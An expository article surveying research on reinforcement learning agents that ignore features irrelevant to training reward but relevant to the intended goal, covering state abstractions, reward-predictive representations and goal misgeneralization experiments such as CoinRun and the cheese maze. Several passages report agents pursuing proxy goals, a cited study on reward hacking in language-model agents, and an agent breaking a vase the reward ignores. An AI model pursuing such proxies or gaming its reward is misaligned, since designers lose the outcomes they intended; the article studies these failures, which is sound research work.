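# Keeping Features That Matter to the Goal but Not to the Reward in Reinforcement Learning

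## What does it mean for a feature to matter to the goal but not to the reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it a high score. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. They write a rule for the score, run the program through many practice situations, and adjust it after each batch so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They usually want the program to work in new situations too, as when a delivery robot trained in one city has to find the right door in another.

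Training on a score also pushes the program to register whatever in its surroundings helped to raise the score. If a property of the world makes no difference to the score during training, nothing pushes the program to register it, even if that property later determines whether the program succeeds.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning agent

The program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state*, meaning the full situation at that moment. The agent receives an *observation*, which may show only part of the state (the pixels of a screen, say), and picks an *action*. The environment moves to a new state and yields a *reward*, a single number. The agent's aim is the total over time, the *return*. With r for the reward at each step, the return from step t onward is

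G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions given what it observes. A *value function* gives the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), that a state can yield little immediate reward and still have a high value, because states with high rewards regularly follow it.

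When observations are images, the agent processes them with a neural network. The first part of the network, the *encoder*, turns the observation o into a much shorter list of numbers, z = φ(o), which is the agent's *representation* of the situation. Two further networks, called heads, receive only z, not the observation itself. The *actor* carries out the policy by turning z into probabilities for the actions, and the *critic* turns z into an estimate of value. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used this arrangement in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with both heads on top of one shared image-processing network. If z contains no information about the position of a coin, neither the actions nor the value estimates can depend on that position.

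Each round of training produces two errors. The critic's error is the squared gap between its estimate of the return and a target that the training algorithm computes from the rewards the agent later collected. The actor's error is an error in a looser sense. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. An algorithm then traces both errors back through the network and shifts every weight, including the encoder's, in the direction that would have reduced them. In the simplest set-up, nothing else shapes the encoder. A *feature* is a property of the situation, such as which side the coin is on. It enters the representation either because it helped reduce one of the two errors or by luck, since a network with random starting weights lets some information through.

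What information an encoder keeps depends on the errors that train it. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compares a shared encoder with separate encoders for the actor and critic, using the same games and changing only the errors that train each encoder. The games come from Procgen, a suite of simple video games with computer-generated levels. Compared with the shared encoder, the critic's encoder held 35% more information about which training level was on the screen, and the actor's held 20% less.

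Reward determines what the encoder learns unless designers add other training signals. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes extra heads that reconstruct the observation or predict the next representation. Their errors are also used to train the shared encoder.

### A corridor with a coin and a lamp

Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a coin at one end. Reaching the coin's end gives a reward of 1, reaching the other end gives 0, and the episode finishes in either case. The corridor also has a lamp, which gives no reward. Throughout training, the designer puts the coin and the lamp at the same end, on the left in half the episodes and on the right in the other half. The intended goal is to reach the coin.

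The coin can be on the left or the right, and so can the lamp, which gives four possible situations. Training includes only the two in which the coin and lamp are on the same side. A policy needs a direction for all four situations, but training determines only two of them. The other two directions can be chosen in four ways, so four different policies have a perfect record in training.

| Where the agent goes when coin and lamp are at different ends | Success in training | Success once coin and lamp are independent |
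|---|---|---|
| To the coin | 100% | 100% |
| To the lamp | 100% | 50% |
| Always left | 100% | 75% |
| Always right | 100% | 75% |

The last column comes from counting cases. When the coin and the lamp are placed independently, they end up together half the time, and all four policies succeed in those cases. When they are apart, the lamp-follower always fails, and the two one-sided policies fail half the time.

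The lamp-follower drops to 50%, which is what an agent that couldn't see the corridor would score. It still walks straight to the lamp, because reaching the lamp is a *proxy goal*, one that earned full reward in training but differs from the intended goal elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues saw agents do something similar in the video game CoinRun, where they ran past the coin. The lamp-follower's representation only needs to include which side the lamp is on. The coin's position can be entirely missing from z without either head making more errors in training.

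Reward does not distinguish among the four policies, but which one an agent learns is far from random. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one kind of object in a maze, then put them in mazes with two objects where training had not determined which one to reach. For about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Shape generally affected the agents' preferences more than colour did.

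### The definition

A feature is *reward-irrelevant* if it doesn't help predict reward during training once the other features are known. It is *goal-relevant* if the agent must take it into account to achieve the intended goal in some situation the agent may face. Problems arise when a feature is both.

Information theory makes this exact. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about a quantity Y in bits, where an even chance between two outcomes is one bit. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The *conditional mutual information* between a feature F and Y, given X, is the further drop in uncertainty that comes from learning F as well:

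I(F; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, F)

It is zero exactly when F and Y are independent given X, as Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, set out. Now let F be the feature in question, X all the other features, A the actions, G the return and Y success at the intended goal. A feature matters to the goal but not to the reward when

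A feature F matters to the goal but not to the reward if, in training, it adds no information about the return G once the agent's other information X and its action A are known, but it does add information about how well the goal is met, Y, in some other situation the agent may meet. Formally, I(F; G | X, A) = 0 in training, and I(F; Y | X, A) > 0 in that other situation.

The actions in this calculation should vary at random. If the agent always succeeds, its return is always the same, so no feature carries information about the return, not even the feature the agent relies on.

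In the corridor example, F is the end with the coin, and X is the end with the lamp. In training, the lamp's end and the agent's direction determine the return, so knowing the coin's end adds 0 bits of information. If the coin and lamp are placed independently, the lamp's end and the agent's direction leave a 50% chance of success. Knowing the coin's end as well determines whether the agent succeeds, so it adds 1 bit.

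A feature can cause the reward and still add no information about it, because information measures prediction, and a cause can be useless for prediction when something else always accompanies it. Removing the coin would remove the reward, while the lamp could burn out without affecting the score, yet the coin adds nothing to the prediction if the lamp always accompanies it. *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (Vergara and Estévez, 2015) gives a minimal example. Suppose the outcome C is simply x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁. Then x₁ adds zero information about C once x₂ is known, although C is x₁ by definition.

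Statisticians call a feature *strongly relevant* if it supplies information that no other feature supplies, and *weakly relevant* if other features could replace the information it supplies. *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* applies these terms to matching features. Both features in the pair are weakly relevant and one is redundant, so a learner can drop one. The coin and the lamp are interchangeable on the training data, and only the designer's intention makes losing the coin worse than losing the lamp.

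### Three ways to carry no information about reward

The agent can ignore the coin and still earn the reward because the coin coincides with another feature. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with nearly the same corridor. An agent had to fetch a pill from one end of a T-shaped maze, and in training the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the pill's side. The trained agent reached the pill in about 99% of runs, so watching it gave no hint of a problem. When the researchers set the pill's side independently of the floor, success fell to about 50%. A second agent, trained on all four combinations of floor and side, stayed at 99.6%. The experiment took little effort because the researchers already suspected the floor. They point out that moving the pill is enough to reveal that something is wrong, but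 finding out what the agent follows instead can be much harder.

A correlation between features can make an agent fail even when its behaviour depends on the right feature. Dunion and colleagues describe a task in which an object's size determines the best action and its colour happens to correlate with its size. Because the two vary together, the encoder may represent both with a single number. If it does, showing the agent a familiar size in an unfamiliar colour changes that number, and the policy fails on a size it had already mastered. Such correlations can arise even if the designer doesn't introduce them. As an agent improves, it spends more time near the goal, so its position becomes correlated with the goal's.

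A feature can also drop out because it never varies in training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments, includes one where the agent must cross a lake of lava by a bridge. Training uses one fixed layout, and the test moves the bridge up or down by one cell. Because the bridge's position never changes in training, it has zero entropy and cannot carry information about anything, and more practice in the same layout does not help. An agent that has memorised a sequence of moves earns the same reward as one that locates the bridge each time, until the bridge moves.

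That example dates from when agents started from random weights. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on the same suite. Before reinforcement learning, they scored well below zero on the lava task. During it, their validation performance rose closely with their training reward, including at 7 and 14 billion parameters. This is probably because a language model has already learned something about lava and bridges from text, so reward isn't the only thing that has shaped its representation. The models did worse on other tasks in the suite. Where they had to avoid water, the smaller models learned to walk into it, probably because water and the goal both end the episode.

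The remaining possibility is that a feature varies freely and coincides with nothing, but has no use yet. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) gives the everyday example of a hungry person who sorts the objects in a room by whether they are edible, and a cold person who sorts the same objects by whether they give heat. Animals seem to store some information they do not currently need. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes classic maze experiments by the psychologist Edward Tolman and others, in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored food and water on their way through. When the rats were put back in the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right places.

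Lampinen and colleagues then gave artificial agents a comparable test. Each maze held 20 objects. During training, 15 served as navigation targets and the other 5 never did, though the agent passed those 5 many times. The set of 5 differed from maze to maze, so the agent had practice fetching these kinds of object, but it had never needed to know where the 5 were in that particular maze. The agents did much worse when asked to go to these objects than to the trained targets. Training also required the agents to reconstruct what they saw, so the encoder had not simply left out the objects. The agents had failed to store the locations in a form they could act on later.

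Much of the field aims to remove such features. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) describes the aim as a compact representation that discards whatever the policy and the value function do not need. Echchahed and Castro give the colour of buildings as an example of what a self-driving car can ignore. Ignoring a feature is sound if it is a *nuisance feature*, one that matters neither to the reward nor to any intended goal. But whether building colour is a nuisance feature depends on what people will ask of the car. It matters to the goal if a passenger wants to get out at the yellow house.

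### When the reward itself leaves something out

So far, the reward has been right. The agent received it for getting the coin, which is what the designer wanted. A different failure arises when the reward omits something the designer cares about. Sutton and Barto warn of this in a later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where they insist that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished".

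Suppose the corridor also contains a vase. The designer wants it to stay whole, but the reward depends only on the coin, and the quickest route goes through the vase, so the agent breaks it. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from the lamp-follower's by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. The lamp-follower gets 0 whenever it walks away from the coin, so its mistake shows up in the reward, while the agent that breaks the vase still gets full reward.

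An agent may encode the vase's position and condition precisely and still break it, because nothing it is maximising depends on the vase. Encoding them does make it possible to correct the reward. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) uses rewards of the form r(s) = θᵀφ(s), where φ(s) is a list of numbers representing the state s and θ gives each number a weight. Correcting such a reward means changing the weights. If a state with a whole vase and a state with a broken one have the same φ, they get the same reward under every possible θ, and the same holds for any other formula that takes only φ as input. If φ does record the breakage, a negative weight on it expresses what the designer wanted. Someone still has to supply that weight, and until they do, it stays at zero and the agent keeps breaking vases.

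## How much can an agent ignore and still earn full reward?

An agent that breaks the vase loses no reward if it fails to notice. In a simple enough task, an agent can treat every situation as the same and still act perfectly. Researchers have worked out fairly precisely how much reward an agent loses at each degree of ignorance.

Researchers describe what an agent ignores with a *state abstraction*, a rule φ that assigns every state to a group. The agent receives only the group, so it cannot distinguish two states that φ puts together. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. On a grid N cells wide and M cells long, the agent can ignore how far it is from the side walls, which reduces N × M states to M. An encoder does the same when it maps two observations to the same z.

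### Five degrees of forgetting

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts abstractions into five types. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task in terms of its states, actions, rewards, and the chances of moving from one state to another. The types differ in what two states must have in common before they can be merged, and most of these conditions concern action values. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. Q*(s, a) is the same quantity under the best policy.

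| What the abstraction preserves | Two states may share a group only if | Planning in the merged task | Q-learning in the merged task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | each action brings the same reward and the same chances of reaching each group | finds the best policy | finds the best policy |
| The values of all policies | each action has the same value under any policy | finds the best policy | finds the best policy |
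| The optimal values | each action has the same value under the best policy | finds the best policy | finds the best policy |
| The best action and its value | the best action is the same and is worth the same | finds the best policy | may never settle, but still ranks the best action first |
| Only the best action | the best action is the same | can produce a worse policy | can settle on a worse policy |

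The table lists the types of abstraction from finest to coarsest. Li and colleagues proved that an abstraction that meets one row's condition also meets the conditions in all the rows below, so each step down permits more merging. The last two columns give the guarantees that Walsh, Li and Littman list for the five types in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Planning here means calculating a policy from a known model of the merged task, and Q-learning estimates action values from experience.

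Walsh and colleagues also describe a small grid world that shows which variables coarser abstractions discard. Every state has four variables: the agent's X and Y coordinates, a colour and a counter. Besides moving, the agent can advance the counter, for a penalty of 1, or advance the colour, for a penalty of 1 plus the current colour's number. Neither action ever helps. An abstraction that preserves the optimal values has to keep X, Y and the colour, because the penalty for advancing the colour depends on the current colour, but it can discard the counter. One that preserves the best action and its value needs only X and Y, and one that preserves only the best action needs just X. Although the best action depends only on X, planning with X alone yields a suboptimal policy.

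Suppose an agent reaches a fork in a path. Going left gives a reward of −1 and leads to a room where pressing a button gives 10. Going right gives 0 and leads to a room where pressing the button gives 1. Pressing the button is the best action in both rooms, so an abstraction that preserves only the best action may merge them. In the merged task, both branches lead to the same room, where the button gives a reward between 1 and 10, so going right looks better. The agent then earns 1 instead of 9. The merged representation can still express the best policy (go left, then press), but it has lost the difference in value that a planner needs to find it. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which adjusts the policy directly, may still succeed.

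Abstractions that preserve the best action and its value cause a milder problem. The states they merge can differ in how bad the other actions are, so Q-learning's estimates for those actions change with how often the agent visits each state.

Even the strictest type of abstraction, which preserves the model and is also called bisimulation, can discard more than its name suggests. It must keep only the rewards and the probabilities of moving between groups of states. If breaking the vase changes neither the reward nor the agent's movement, the abstraction can group a corridor containing a whole vase with the same corridor containing a broken one. Every guarantee in the table can therefore hold for an agent whose representation leaves out the vase entirely.

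Researchers still use the hierarchy, and some recent work has even weaker requirements. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) starts from the hierarchy but does not require an abstraction to preserve the model. It evaluates a summary of the situation by how well a fixed language-model agent performs when using that summary.

### Nine states, three states, one state

Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, compare two kinds of abstraction. A *reward-maximizing* abstraction keeps enough information for the agent to earn as much reward as possible. A *reward-predictive* abstraction keeps enough to predict the rewards that follow any sequence of actions, including sequences that no competent agent would choose. For every starting state s and every sequence of actions a_1, …, a_t, it satisfies

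E[R_1, …, R_t | s, a_1, …, a_t] = E[R_1, …, R_t | φ(s), a_1, …, a_t]

so the group gives the same expected rewards as the exact state.

Their example is the column world, a 3 × 3 grid in which the agent can move up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 when it steps from the middle column into the right column, and 0 otherwise.

The row never affects the reward, so a reward-predictive abstraction can merge the three cells of each column, reducing nine states to three. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trace one path through both versions. The agent starts in the left column and moves right, down and right again. On the full grid, its rewards are 0, 0 and 1. In the three-state version, it moves from left to middle, stays in the middle when it moves down, and then enters the right column, earning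 the same rewards. Merging any two columns would make some reward predictions wrong. For example, moving right earns 1 from the middle column but 0 from the left one.

To act well, the agent doesn't even need to know its column. Moving right is the best action wherever the agent can still collect the reward, so a reward-maximizing abstraction can merge all nine cells into one state. Lehnert and colleagues construct this one-state task by averaging over the cells. Moving right earns 1 from three of the nine cells, so it earns 1/3 in the merged task, and the other three actions earn 0. An agent that picks the action with the highest reward correctly moves right, but it wrongly predicts rewards of 1/3, 0 and 1/3 for the sequence right, down, right.

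The one-state version belongs at the lowest level of Li and colleagues' hierarchy because merging the left and middle columns preserves the best action but not its value. Moving right is worth 1 in the middle column but only γ in the left column, where the reward is one step further away.

### When the rewarded column moves

If the reward moves to the middle column, the agent must go right from the left column and left from the right column. An agent with a single state has to follow the same rule in all nine cells, so it can't act optimally on both sides. Further training can't fix this, because its representation doesn't distinguish the two sides. An agent with three states has to learn a new policy, but its existing representation is enough. In Lehnert and colleagues' second task, a barrier between columns also moves, and the three states still suffice.

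The one-state version still works after some changes. If the reward moved to the left-hand column, "always go left" would work perfectly. Ignoring the column is harmless as long as one action is best everywhere, but an agent that has seen only one task cannot know whether that will stay true.

One hand-made example doesn't show how general the advantage is, so Lehnert and colleagues tested every possible abstraction of nine states, which means all 21,147 ways to sort them into groups. On a single task, they measured the reward each abstraction's policy earned over 20 runs of ten steps, and the abstraction's error in predicting the rewards along 20 random walks of the same length. They then took the best 5% on each measure and tested how much reward those abstractions earned in other tasks.

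The researchers did this for three sets of tasks: column worlds, 100 randomly generated tasks that shared a hidden three-state structure, and small mazes in which both the reward and the walls moved. In all three sets, the abstractions that had predicted rewards best earned more in the new tasks, on average, than those that had earned the most in the original task. The mazes were the hardest test because no abstraction could shrink them without losing information. The advantage in the mazes became smaller when the researchers allowed only three groups, because an agent needs to know where it is in the maze and three groups are too few to record that.

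In a second experiment, agents built up a library of abstractions over sequences of 20 tasks, each with one of two hidden structures. An agent that chose abstractions by their predictions needed only two to earn full reward throughout, matching the number of hidden structures. An agent that chose them by reward needed at least four or five, and at some settings it stored a new one for almost every task, which amounts to memorising the solutions.

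Both experiments gave the agents complete tables of rewards and transitions. In a third experiment, the agents learned by trial and error in five 10 × 10 mazes, with 200 episodes in each. The researchers added an irrelevant variable, either a light that switched on and off at random or a colour that changed at random in half of the maze, which turned the 100 positions into 200 states. In the first two mazes, the reward-predictive agent learned to ignore the light and the colour. It reused both abstractions in the remaining three mazes and learned faster there, even when the maze was a mirror image of the one where it had learned the abstraction. The reward-maximizing agent reused an abstraction only in the third maze, which was identical to the first.

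In the last test, agents learn to play scales on a guitar. The state is a grid of zeros and ones that marks positions on the fretboard, and the agent chooses the next of 12 notes. A correct note earns 0 and a wrong one earns −1. Several positions can produce the same note, and a reward-predictive abstraction merges them. The agents first learned the scale C-D-E-F-G-A-B, all at about the same speed, and then A-B-C-D-E-F-G. In the one run of ten that Lehnert and colleagues plot in detail, the agent with the reward-predictive abstraction played the second scale correctly after ten episodes. The agent that reused successor features, which predict how often it will reach each kind of state under its old policy, had not yet learned the scale by then.

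These results make a good case for keeping what predicts reward, but the conditions were favourable. Every task except the small mazes in the first experiment had an exact compression for the agent to find. The agents also stored what they learned in tables with one entry per state, and the researchers leave images and neural networks to future work.

### What reward prediction leaves out

A reward-predictive abstraction still drops whatever never affects reward in the tasks that produced it. The three states of the column world contain no information about rows. If the reward moves to the middle row, the agent must go down from the top row and up from the bottom one, but it cannot tell these rows apart. Lehnert and colleagues point out that a column abstraction would be useless in tasks arranged by rows. Similarly, ignoring the light in the mazes speeds up learning until some task requires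 the agent to reach a lit cell.

While learning each new task, Lehnert and colleagues' agents also kept the full, unmerged state, which they could use when no stored abstraction fitted. The researchers call this critical for efficient learning and generalization. An agent whose actor and critic receive only z has no full state to fall back on.

The training data is another limit. Lehnert and Littman trained their representations on random behaviour that covered every state and action, and they warn that with less coverage a representation may predict only some reward sequences accurately. The corridor lacks this coverage because the coin and the lamp never separate during training. A representation that records the agent's position and the lamp's end, but not the coin's, passes as reward-predictive in training. No condition in the hierarchy excludes it either, because it distinguishes all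 the training states. After training, when the coin and the lamp separate, it starts to merge states that need different actions.

Predicting expected reward can also hide risk. In another of Lehnert and Littman's examples, one state leads to a steady reward of 0.5 per step. A second state leads, with equal probability, either to 1 per step or to nothing. The expected rewards are identical, so a representation made of real-valued vectors, like an encoder's, can give both states the same vector and still predict expected reward without error. If it does, the agent can't use the representation to avoid the gamble, even if its designer wants it to.

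### What trained networks merge

A deep reinforcement learning agent's encoder develops an abstraction as it learns. Early in training, the critic may be estimating the value of a nearly random policy. Lehnert and Littman construct two states whose action values are equal under a random policy, although their best actions differ. A representation that only has to fit those values can merge the two states, and the agent then cannot learn the best policy until the representation changes. A reward-predictive representation keeps the two states separate.

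Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, tested two standard algorithms in practice. DQN (deep Q-network) learns action values and takes the action with the highest value. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and also learns a value estimate. The researchers gave both agents the same network apart from the output heads and trained them until they consistently solved the same maze, which copies a labyrinth from research on mice and has six two-way choices on the route to the goal.

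Two positions in such a maze can be mirror images, meaning that swapping the directions turns one into the other. For example, in a 2 × 2 grid with the goal in the top right corner, going up from the cell below the goal is equivalent to going right from the cell beside it. Two positions can also be alike because they share the same best action. In the labyrinth, 2.4% of all pairs of positions were mirror images and 30% shared a best action. Only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also mirror images, so the two groupings are easy to tell apart.

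Halvagal and colleagues measured how similar the network's internal activity was for every pair of positions. DQN represented mirror images similarly, but not positions that merely shared a best action. PPO represented positions with the same best action similarly, but not mirror images. This makes sense because DQN has to estimate values accurately, and mirror-image positions in this maze have the same value, while PPO's actor only needs the action. PPO's critic trained the same encoder as the actor, but its value estimates were less accurate than DQN's, and the actor apparently influenced the encoder more. This fits Garcin and colleagues' finding that actors and critics retain different information.

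DQN also learns from a store of past experience, while PPO learns from what its current policy does. To check whether this caused the difference in how they group positions, the researchers trained a third algorithm, Deep SARSA, which learns values as DQN does but from current experience as PPO does. In a smaller maze, Deep SARSA grouped positions the way DQN did, which suggests that the learning objective caused the difference. The pattern was weaker outside the maze. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, DQN and PPO both grouped states by action, and only DQN also gave mirror images a higher similarity. In the video game Pong, DQN gave mirror images only a slightly higher similarity.

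PPO's grouping resembles the bottom row of the hierarchy, which preserves only the best action. But two activity vectors can point in almost the same direction and still differ enough for a later layer to distinguish them. The measurements therefore show which differences each objective shrinks, but not whether it erases any.

A prompted language model did not fit either pattern neatly. Halvagal and colleagues described a maze to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in six text formats. In all six, the model represented positions with the same best action similarly. It represented mirror-image positions similarly only when the text made the maze's structure visible, most clearly in a tree diagram.

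To see whether these differences matter when the task changes, the researchers trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, replaced the output head, and continued training on another. They compared these agents' scores with those of agents trained only on the second game.

| First game, then second game | DQN: second game only | DQN: both games | PPO: second game only | PPO: both games |
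|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, then Breakout | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Space Invaders, then Breakout | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Breakout, then Pong | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| Space Invaders, then Pong | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| Breakout, then Space Invaders | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
| Pong, then Space Invaders | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

DQN scored higher after earlier training on another game in five of the six pairings, although one gain was negligible, and PPO scored lower in five. DQN's only drop was large and came in the move from Space Invaders to Pong, where the axis of symmetry changes direction.

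The averages come from only three runs each, and several of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs. DQN and PPO also differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that their representations caused the gap, and Halvagal and colleagues describe the link as a correlation. A direct test would train PPO with an added objective that makes it represent mirror images alike, which they leave to future work. The benefit to DQN may also disappear with longer training. When they extended training on the first game to 200 million steps, with a single run per pairing, they saw only neutral or negative transfer. They suspect that many of the networks had by then lost some of their ability to learn.

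## What goes wrong when an ignored feature starts to matter?

An agent that ignores a feature can fail in two ways once the feature starts to matter. It may stop acting sensibly, as when an agent has memorised its moves across a bridge over lava and the bridge shifts by one cell. Or it may remain competent but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated this in deep reinforcement learning in 2022. They consider it potentially the more dangerous failure, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause much worse outcomes than an incompetent one.

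### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, a set too varied for memorised moves to work. When they then put the coin in random reachable places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The varied levels had taught them how to get through a level, but not whether the goal was the coin or the end, since the two were in the same place in every training level.

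An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. The trained agents missed it less often than that, so the coin may have influenced them slightly even though it had never moved during training.

The agents missed the coin far less often when it was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, and larger shares helped further. At 2%, an agent that ignores the coin loses a little reward, so training can correct this behavior.

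Telling a wrong goal from plain incompetence is partly a matter of judgement, and Langosco and colleagues tried to make it exact. They compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One treats the path as the work of an agent pursuing some reward function R, and averages over many possible ones:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

where η(R) is the prior probability of R. The other explanation, p_dev(τ), averages over "devices", which are fixed rules for reacting to observations, with no goal behind them. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). On a 20 × 20 grid, the researchers constructed paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that an agent had produced them. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the probability was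 7%. The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun the diagnosis rests on what the agents visibly do.

### A critic that values the wall

Running to the end of the level is consistent with at least two proxy goals, moving right and reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues separated them and found that the actor followed one while the critic's estimates tracked the other.

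In the first test, the critic estimated the value of 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it ran through and kept going right. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. If the actor had learned to seek what the critic valued, it would have stopped there, or come back after passing through.

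In PPO, the actor and critic can learn different goals because the critic only guides the actor's training and doesn't choose actions afterwards. In the training levels, nothing lay beyond the wall, so "move right" and "go to the wall" meant heading in the same direction throughout the level. A critic that values the wall can therefore train an actor that simply moves right. Langosco and colleagues call the result a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Repairing the critic might not be enough, because an actor could learn the wrong goal even from a critic with correct values.

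Both heads shared one encoder, so the mismatch can't come from one head receiving information that the other lacked. These tests also don't show whether the encoder had dropped the coin, because a critic that gives the coin no weight produces the same estimates as one that never receives information about it.

### How often does the cheese have to move?

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then repeated the training with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner, gradually enlarging the region from size 1 to size 16. The mouse got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze as the training region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers because the corner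 was already an imperfect guide during training.

The 2% that worked in CoinRun doesn't apply to every task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the cheese maze with grids of zeros and ones in place of pixels, and varied the share of training levels in which the proxy goal and the intended goal call for different behavior. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until that share reached about 10%. In another of their tasks, where the cheese usually lay on a dish during training and the proxy goal was to reach the dish, 1% was enough. They also point out that 2% was the smallest share above zero that Langosco and colleagues tried in CoinRun, so CoinRun may need even less.

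Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove why a few such levels may not be enough. They scale rewards so that the return in any level lies between 0 and 1, and call the share of training levels that separate the two goals α. An agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training rarely finds the exact best policy. If it can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, then it can stop at the proxy policy, though the proof doesn't show that it will. The same policy can do much worse after training. If a share β of the new levels separate the goals, and the policy loses more than C in each, its average loss exceeds βC.

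Agents that learn to find the cheese may first go through a period of heading for the corner. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a mouse on an open 11 × 11 grid. In the run they illustrate, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it still headed for the top left, but chose a route through the cheese if the cheese lay on the way. In the last stage, it went straight to the cheese.

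In the middle stage, the mouse's route already depended on where the cheese was, so the network must have encoded the cheese's position. Yet the mouse walked away from any cheese that lay below it or to its right.

Each transition came with a sharp fall in *regret*, the gap between the return the agent gets and the best return possible, and a sharp rise in the complexity of the policy. Elliott and colleagues measure complexity by the local learning coefficient, which depends on how regret changes as one varies the network's weights. They also analyse an idealised learner that weighs regret against complexity. It switches from a simple policy to a better but more complex one after about n episodes, where

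n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

Moving the cheese less often shrinks the difference in regret, so the learner keeps going to the corner for longer. The stages in the experiment fit this idealised learner, but how closely real training follows it is an open question.

### A yellow gem or a red line

An agent can also learn to pursue a color instead of the intended goal. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. They then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach it. If the designer wanted lines, this is goal misgeneralization, but the goal in training could have been either yellow things or lines, because the target was always both.

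For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents and found that these networks' apparent preference for colour over shape has a more accidental cause.

They first noticed that the original comparison wasn't quite fair. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. So they drew new objects in pure colours and used small 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends. An agent heading for one object still stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

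The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this change, because the gem was the only yellow object in both tests.

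The likely explanation is how the network receives images, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green with no blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line from either the red or the green grid alone. For an agent that relies on the red grid, a yellow gem stands out and a green line doesn't. In the green grid, the gem and the line are equally bright, and the line also has the familiar shape.

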